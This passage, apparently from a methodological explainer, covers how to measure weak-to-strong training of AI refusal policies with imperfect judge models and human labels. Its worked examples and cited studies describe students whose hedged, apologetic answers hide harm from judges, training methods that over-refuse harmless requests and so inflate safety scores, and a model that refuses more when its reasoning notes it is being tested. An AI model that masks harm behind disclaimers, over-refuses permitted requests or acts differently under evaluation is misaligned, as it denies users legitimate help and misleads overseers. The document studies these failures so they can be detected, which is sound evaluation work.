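$$\Delta = P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{weak judge}) - P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{trusted judge})$$

with the same training method in both terms. If 9% of a student's answers to harmful requests are disclaimed compliance after training with the weak judge and 2% with the trusted one, the weak judge has added 7 percentage points. The researchers should calculate this separately for harmful and harmless requests.

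They would also have to choose the drift penalty, learning rate and stopping point for each method without using the trusted labels, as a real developer would.

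## How can recovered performance be measured without a trusted grader?

The matched experiment ends with people labeling a sample of each student's answers. With 36 students, that is a lot of reading, so most researchers would leave much of it to a judge model. But a judge that misses harmful content in apologetic answers during training will also miss it in the test, so a student that has learned to apologize will look safer than it is.

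### What PGR takes for granted

Burns and colleagues designed PGR for tests with correct answers. On such a test, accuracy is the obvious score, and the ceiling model is trained on correct labels. Grading only requires comparing a predicted label with the correct one, which works equally well for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model.

Written refusals have no single agreed score. A researcher could count harmful answers, unnecessary refusals or useful safe completions. A student may improve on one count while getting worse on another. The ceiling depends on whose policy the trusted supervision follows. If that supervision consists of curt refusals, the ceiling model will probably over-refuse, and a PGR of 1 could mean that the student over-refuses just as much.

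The researcher also has to choose the lower reference point, because a supervisor that only ranks or scores answers hasn't written any of its own. The researcher can have it answer the test requests, but a small model's answers may be harmless only because they make no sense. PGR doesn't account for how the student behaved before training, which mattered in the chess puzzles, so the results should include the untrained student's rates.

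### Harmful and harmless requests

A single PGR for all requests depends on what share of them is harmful. Suppose the supervisor answers 30% of harmful requests harmfully and refuses 10% of harmless ones. The ceiling model's rates are 10% and 5%. The student matches the ceiling on harmful requests but refuses 25% of harmless ones. Its PGR is 1 on harmful requests and −3 on harmless ones. The table shows the combined error rates and PGR for three mixes of requests.

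| Harmful share of the test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Combined PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 11.5% | 9.5% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 20% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 12% | 23.5% | 5.5% | −1.77 |

The same student looks nearly ideal or much worse than its supervisor, depending on a choice that has nothing to do with its training.

Real methods can produce imbalances this large. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses against harmful requests on Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. Two defenses reduced harmful compliance but raised refusals on 500 ordinary exam questions from 1 to 372 with one defense and 393 with the other. A keyword search counted these refusals, so the exact numbers may be off, but a test of only harmful requests would not have revealed this increase.

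### When a judge's errors cancel

Let $\theta$ be the share of a model's answers that are truly harmful, $c$ the share of those that the judge catches (one minus its rate of missed harm), and $f$ its rate of false alarms. The judge then reports a harmful rate of

$$p = c\,\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (c-f)\,\theta$$

If $c$ and $f$ are the same for all three models, then $f$ drops out when one measured rate is subtracted from another, and $c-f$ drops out in the division:

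$$\frac{p_{\text{student}} - p_{\text{sup}}}{p_{\text{ceiling}} - p_{\text{sup}}} = \frac{(c-f)(\theta_{\text{student}} - \theta_{\text{sup}})}{(c-f)(\theta_{\text{ceiling}} - \theta_{\text{sup}})} = \text{PGR}$$

So even a poor judge can give the right PGR. Suppose the true harmful rates are 30% for the supervisor, 20% for the student and 10% for the ceiling model, which makes PGR 0.5. A judge that catches only 40% of harmful answers and flags 20% of safe ones reports rates of 26%, 24% and 22%, and PGR is still 0.5. The judge's errors don't bias the result, but they shrink the differences between the models, so measuring those differences takes many more answers.

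The cancellation fails if the student's style changes the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from the supervisor and the ceiling model, but only 60% of those from the student, because the student hedges. The judge also flags 5% of safe answers from all three.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.50 |
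| Share of harm caught | 90% | 60% | 90% | |
| Measured harmful rate | 30.5% | 16% | 13.5% | 0.85 |

The student has closed half of the gap but appears to have closed 85% of it. If it had made no progress and still gave harmful answers 30% of the time, the judge would report 21.5%, and PGR would be 0.53 entirely because of hedging.

When only the student's catch rate $c_s$ differs, the error in PGR is

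$$\frac{(c - c_s)\,\theta_{\text{student}}}{(c-f)(\theta_{\text{sup}} - \theta_{\text{ceiling}})}$$

which is 0.35 in the example. If the supervisor and the ceiling model were only 5 points apart instead of 20, the error would be four times as large.

False alarms can distort the result in the other direction. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harm from every model but also flags 15% of the student's safe answers, because the student writes safe completions that discuss dangerous topics. The judge then flags 30% of the student's answers overall, and PGR falls to 0.03. The student's more helpful answers would make it appear to have learned almost nothing.

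Researchers can't assume that error rates are equal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy depended on the model that wrote the answers, the type of attack that produced them and the answers' topic. Weak-to-strong training may widen these differences because it favors whatever style the weak judge overrates, and the judge used for testing may overrate the same style.

### Correcting the measured rates

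If a researcher knows the judge's error rates, the equation for $p$ can be solved for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - \hat f}{\hat c - \hat f}$$

The hats mark estimates. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and was meant for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. People label a sample of answers, the researcher compares their labels with the judge's to estimate $c$ and $f$, and the formula corrects the judge's rate on the full set. The formula fails when $c$ equals $f$, because the judge then flags harmful and safe answers equally often and its verdicts carry no information.

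For the hedging student, the formula gives $(16-5)/(60-5)$, or 20%, which is the true rate. But measuring $c$ and $f$ for this student requires labels for its own answers. Measuring the judge once and using the same $c$ and $f$ for every model takes less labeling, and is valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is harmful. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for instance, used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments. It measured its judge's errors on pairs of comments involving AI reviewers, then applied those error rates to pairs from two human reviewers. The paper describes the assumption that the rates carry over as plausible but untested.

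Correcting all three measured rates with the same error rates leaves PGR unchanged, because the correction subtracts the same number from each rate and divides each by the same number. Another common correction, used in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, multiplies the measured rate by the share of flags that people confirm. This removes false alarms but can't account for harm that the judge missed. The table applies each correction to the worked example.

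| Correction | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 16% | 13.5% | 0.85 |
| Share of flags confirmed | 27% | 12% | 9% | 0.83 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | 30% | 12.9% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.50 |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared error rates can badly mislead with real models. Two judges graded answers to biology exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers, so their raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence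 but left intervals more than 90 points wide.

Fiedler recommends reporting $c-f$, known as Youden's $J$, for each model. In the worked example, $J$ is 0.85 for the supervisor and the ceiling model but 0.55 for the student, and this gap is a clear warning. Shared correction can mislead even when the values are similar. On math questions, the two models' values of $J$ were close enough that they could have been equal, yet shared correction made one model look clearly worse when the two were practically tied.

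Researchers could also measure the judge's errors separately for each kind of answer. If the judge catches 90% of plain compliance and 30% of disclaimed compliance, a student whose harmful answers are split evenly between the two would have the 60% catch rate in the example. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction for judges whose accuracy varies across groups of answers. If the judge's errors depended only on the kind of answer, researchers could use the same rates for every model, but they would still have to measure how much of each kind each model writes.

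### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction doesn't need the judge's two error rates at all. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), a small set of trusted labels measures how far a model's predictions are off on average, and the estimate from a much larger set of predictions shifts by that amount. For a harmful rate, this gives

$$\hat\theta = \hat p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - z_j)$$

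where $h_j$ is the human label for answer $j$ in a random sample of $n$, $z_j$ is the judge's label, and both are 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. In a sample of 400 answers from the hedging student, people would mark about 80 as harmful and the judge 64. The difference is 4 percentage points, and adding it to the measured 16% gives 20%.

The judge can be biased in any way, as long as the human labels are correct and the labeled sample is drawn at random from the same model's answers to the same requests. The sample must include answers the judge passed. But when the judge is bad, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

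A judge also saves fewer human labels than its accuracy suggests. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones, whereas in weak-to-strong evaluation the judge is usually weaker than the model it evaluates.

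With unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Take a very safe model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and a judge that catches all of them but also flags 2% of safe answers. The judge is right 98% of the time, yet about half of its flags are false and it saves only about half of the labels. In the worked example, 100 human labels combined with the judge are worth about 350 labels alone for the supervisor, but only about 156 for the hedging student.

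Estimating PGR takes many labels because it combines three uncertain rates. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for one fairly inaccurate judge, about 200 labels would narrow the 95% confidence interval for a single rate to 10 percentage points. With 400 random labels for each of the three models in the worked example, 1,200 in total, the interval for PGR runs from about 0.33 to 0.67. Without the judge, it runs from 0.26 to 0.74. Those figures assume the best weighting, a very large number of judge verdicts and separate samples for each model.

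These labels are necessary even when the judge usually agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of $r$ can be off by as much as $1-r$ in either direction, and the direction may differ between models. With 95% agreement on all three models in the example, each measured rate could be off by 5 points, which would allow any PGR from 0 to 1.

### When the human labels are weak too

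These corrections treat human labels as the truth. If the reviewers have the same weakness as the judge, the corrected rates will reflect the reviewers' errors. For example, if they recognize all harmful answers from the supervisor and the ceiling model but miss a quarter of the student's, the corrected rates become 30% for the supervisor, 15% for the student and 10% for the ceiling model, and PGR is 0.75. Collecting more labels from the same reviewers only narrows the confidence interval around that wrong value.

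A grader no better than the supervisor can even penalize improvement. Suppose a grader sorts 100 prompts into safe and unsafe and gets 80 right. A model that gets the same 80 right, plus 10 more, disagrees with the grader on 10 prompts and scores 90%. A perfect model disagrees on 20 and scores 80%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the models being graded are right wherever the grader is. To illustrate it, they had GPT-4 grade Claude Sonnet's answers to exam questions, along with copies of those answers in which they had corrected some of the mistakes. The copies with more corrections ranked lower.

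One remedy is to treat ordinary reviewers as another imperfect judge and correct their labels with a smaller set from experts. The same mathematics applies, as Dorner and colleagues point out, and so does the limit on how far the correction reduces the number of expert labels needed. For refusals, the experts may also disagree because the policy is unclear. No correction can resolve that disagreement, but a researcher can show how much it affects the results.

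Suppose reviewers agree that 29% of the supervisor's answers, 15% of the student's and 9% of the ceiling model's are harmful, and disagree about another 2%, 8% and 2%, respectively. The PGR is 0.70 if disputed answers count as safe and 0.40 if they count as harmful. Reporting this range is more informative than reporting its midpoint, 0.55, especially since a student that hedges will probably produce more disputed answers than the other two models.

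If even the experts can't recognize the harm, the true PGR is unknown. Researchers can still run an experiment in which they know more than the reviewers, for example by withholding the reference material reviewers would need to see that a set of instructions is dangerous. This would measure the weak reviewers' error in the experiment, but not on requests that nobody can judge.

### Measuring progress toward a perfect score

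A trainer without a trusted ceiling model can use a perfect score instead. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did this in a study at Anthropic where Claude agents developed training methods for ten alignment failures. For each benchmark, they calculated the closed fraction:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

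The baseline is the same model's score before training. A model that improves from 60% safe answers to 80% has closed half of the distance to 100%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks (the $k$-th root of the product of $k$ fractions). If a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the distance on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline gets zero.

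On jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, the best method closed 67% of the gap for Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. This was the best result from about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it somewhat. The winning methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

The closed fraction shows how far a model is from perfect behavior on the test, but not how much of the remaining gap is due to weak supervision. A student at 80% might have reached 81% or 99% with trusted supervision. If the researcher trains a ceiling model, dividing the student's closed fraction by the ceiling's gives PGR with the untrained student as the lower reference.

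One of the Anthropic experiments comes close to this. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which then closed 65% of the gap in an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The ratio of the two, about 0.90, is a generous estimate because Sonnet had tested over 50 solutions against the audit, while Anthropic's training had to cover much more than the audit's ten failures.

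A judge's errors distort the closed fraction even if its error rates are the same for every model, because the perfect score is fixed rather than measured by the judge. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A model that improves from 40% harmful answers to 20% then appears to go from 39% to 22%, so its closed fraction is 0.44 instead of 0.5. A perfectly safe model would reach only 0.87 instead of 1.

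### Would the study's checks catch over-refusal?

The main experiments rejected methods that clearly damaged performance on exam questions (MMLU), school math (GSM8K) or following precise instructions (IFEval). None of these tests contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model could refuse all such requests and still pass. Refusals wouldn't affect the exam score at all, because it depends only on which of four letters the model assigns the highest probability. A method could also pass despite a decline of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points, since declines within that range could be noise.

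The study's appendix describes further jailbreak experiments with an "unchanged" over-refusal check, which suggests that the main jailbreak run used it too, though the main description doesn't list it. When agents optimized for HarmBench alone, methods that failed the check closed 80.1% of the gap on that benchmark, while methods that passed closed 28.6%. The worst method answered only 6% of harmless requests. Passing required answering at least 58%, so a method could pass while refusing up to 42%.

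Chen and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety problems at once and audited submissions for over-refusal. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 had become too reluctant to help. The best rejected submission scored 48.0 for overall safety, compared with 21.6 for the best one that passed, so without the audit, over-refusal would have more than doubled the apparent progress. But the audit measured over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations used to measure safety, so it could have missed refusals of ordinary questions.

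These results strongly support testing harmless requests separately. Adding that test to the geometric mean is a poor substitute. If the untrained model already answers nearly all harmless requests, it has little room to improve, and one extra refusal could reduce the whole score to zero.

### Withheld labels, blinded comparisons and unlike judges

A researcher who repeatedly checks a set of expert labels while choosing methods will gradually tune the student to those labels. Chen and colleagues stored their held-out benchmarks under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read. They also found that when agents optimized for a single jailbreak benchmark, the best methods raised scores on it, but the average change on three unseen refusal benchmarks was close to zero. Expert labels are most useful if the researcher sets them aside before training and uses them once.

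Experts should also spend more of their time on answers that are hard to judge, provided the estimate is weighted to correct for this. For example, if two judges disagree on a tenth of all answers but those answers make up half of the experts' sample, each must count one-ninth as much as each of the others. Without this correction, the disputed answers would carry half the weight in the estimate instead of a tenth.

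Blinded comparisons need less precise judgment. A reviewer sees two answers to the same request, in random order and without the models' names, and picks the one that gives less harmful detail or more useful safe help. This can confirm that a student is better than its supervisor or worse than the ceiling model. But a win rate can't replace the rates in PGR, because it doesn't show how many answers are harmful. Hiding the names also doesn't remove bias toward apologies. A second group of reviewers could compare the same answers without the opening apologies and disclaimers. A large change in the results would show that the wording had influenced the first group.

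Judges with different training and developers can expose a problem when they disagree. If one gives a PGR of 0.85 and another 0.5, at least one of them isn't grading the three models by the same standard. Agreement is weaker evidence, since Fiedler's two judges came from different developers and still both ranked the wrong biology model first.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, combined several such checks. Their main judge was a Claude model, and none of the five models they tested was from the Claude family. A person who hadn't seen the judge's verdicts labeled 185 answers and agreed closely with it about harm (kappa 0.86), while GPT-4o agreed less closely on 250 answers (0.67). They also put each of 370 harmful requests in five forms, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Depending on the model,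 5% to 13% of the requests that got a safe answer in their original form got an unsafe one in another. Repeating the original wording five times at temperature 0 produced no new unsafe labels in the two models checked. In a separate test, models refused another form of 6% to 18% of the harmless requests they had answered in the original form. A PGR based on one wording per request can therefore miss both kinds of failure, even if each model answers many times.

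### Models that notice the test

Even a perfect grader can only judge the behavior a test produces. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied whether Qwen3-32B behaved differently when its written reasoning mentioned being tested. They chose 55 harmful prompts that often led the model to mention this and sampled 500 answers to each.

| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of all samples | Refused |
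|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety limits | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Some prompts may both look more like tests and be easier to refuse, so the table alone doesn't show that noticing a test causes refusals. But the difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same prompts. The model complied 57.3% of the time when it mentioned a test of its abilities and 25.2% when it mentioned a test of its safety. Inserting sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning also changed how often it complied, but the paper is inconsistent about whether compliance rose or fell. The results come from one model and from prompts chosen to raise suspicion, so these rates don't apply to ordinary tests.

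This behavior could distort PGR if strong models notice tests more often than weak ones. Suppose that outside the test, the supervisor gives harmful answers 30% of the time, the student 20% and the ceiling model 10%, so PGR is 0.5. If noticing the test halves the rates of the student and ceiling model, which are both trained from the same strong model, but doesn't affect the supervisor, the rates become 30%, 10% and 5%, and PGR rises to 0.8. Better grading can't correct this, because the student did give fewer harmful answers during the test.

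### A reporting protocol

A researcher could use the following procedure to compare refusal policies trained under weak supervision.

1. **Write the policy before training.** Define harmful answers, over-refusal and safe completions, with examples of borderline cases. Decide which model is the lower reference and what supervision trains the ceiling.
2. **Build two sets of requests.** Pair harmful and harmless requests on the same topics, and write each in several forms. Include requests on which the supervisor was unsure, since blind-spot deception occurs there. Set aside a final test that nobody uses to choose methods.
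3. **Collect answers under the same conditions.** Give the supervisor, the untrained student, the trained student and the ceiling model the same system prompt and temperature, and sample several answers to each request.
4. **Use a judge that played no part in training.** Ask it about harm and refusal separately. Judge some answers twice to measure noise, and give a sample to a second, unlike judge.
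5. **Label a random sample from every model.** Include answers that the judge passed. Hide the model's name and the judge's verdict from the reviewers, and record their disagreements. A few hundred labels per model may still leave a wide interval for PGR.
6. **Check and correct the judge for each model.** Report its catch rate, false-alarm rate and $J$ with confidence intervals, then correct each model's rates with that model's own labels.
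7. **Look for signs of test awareness.** Report how often each model's reasoning mentions being tested, and compare its refusal rates with and without such remarks. Repeat part of the test with requests that look like ordinary use.
8. **Report the rates before PGR.** Give raw and corrected rates for harmful and harmless requests separately, then a PGR for each. To calculate the confidence interval, resample whole requests and keep all the models' answers to a request together. Repeat the calculation with disputed answers counted as safe and then as harmful. If the interval for the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling includes zero, leave PGR out and report only the rates.
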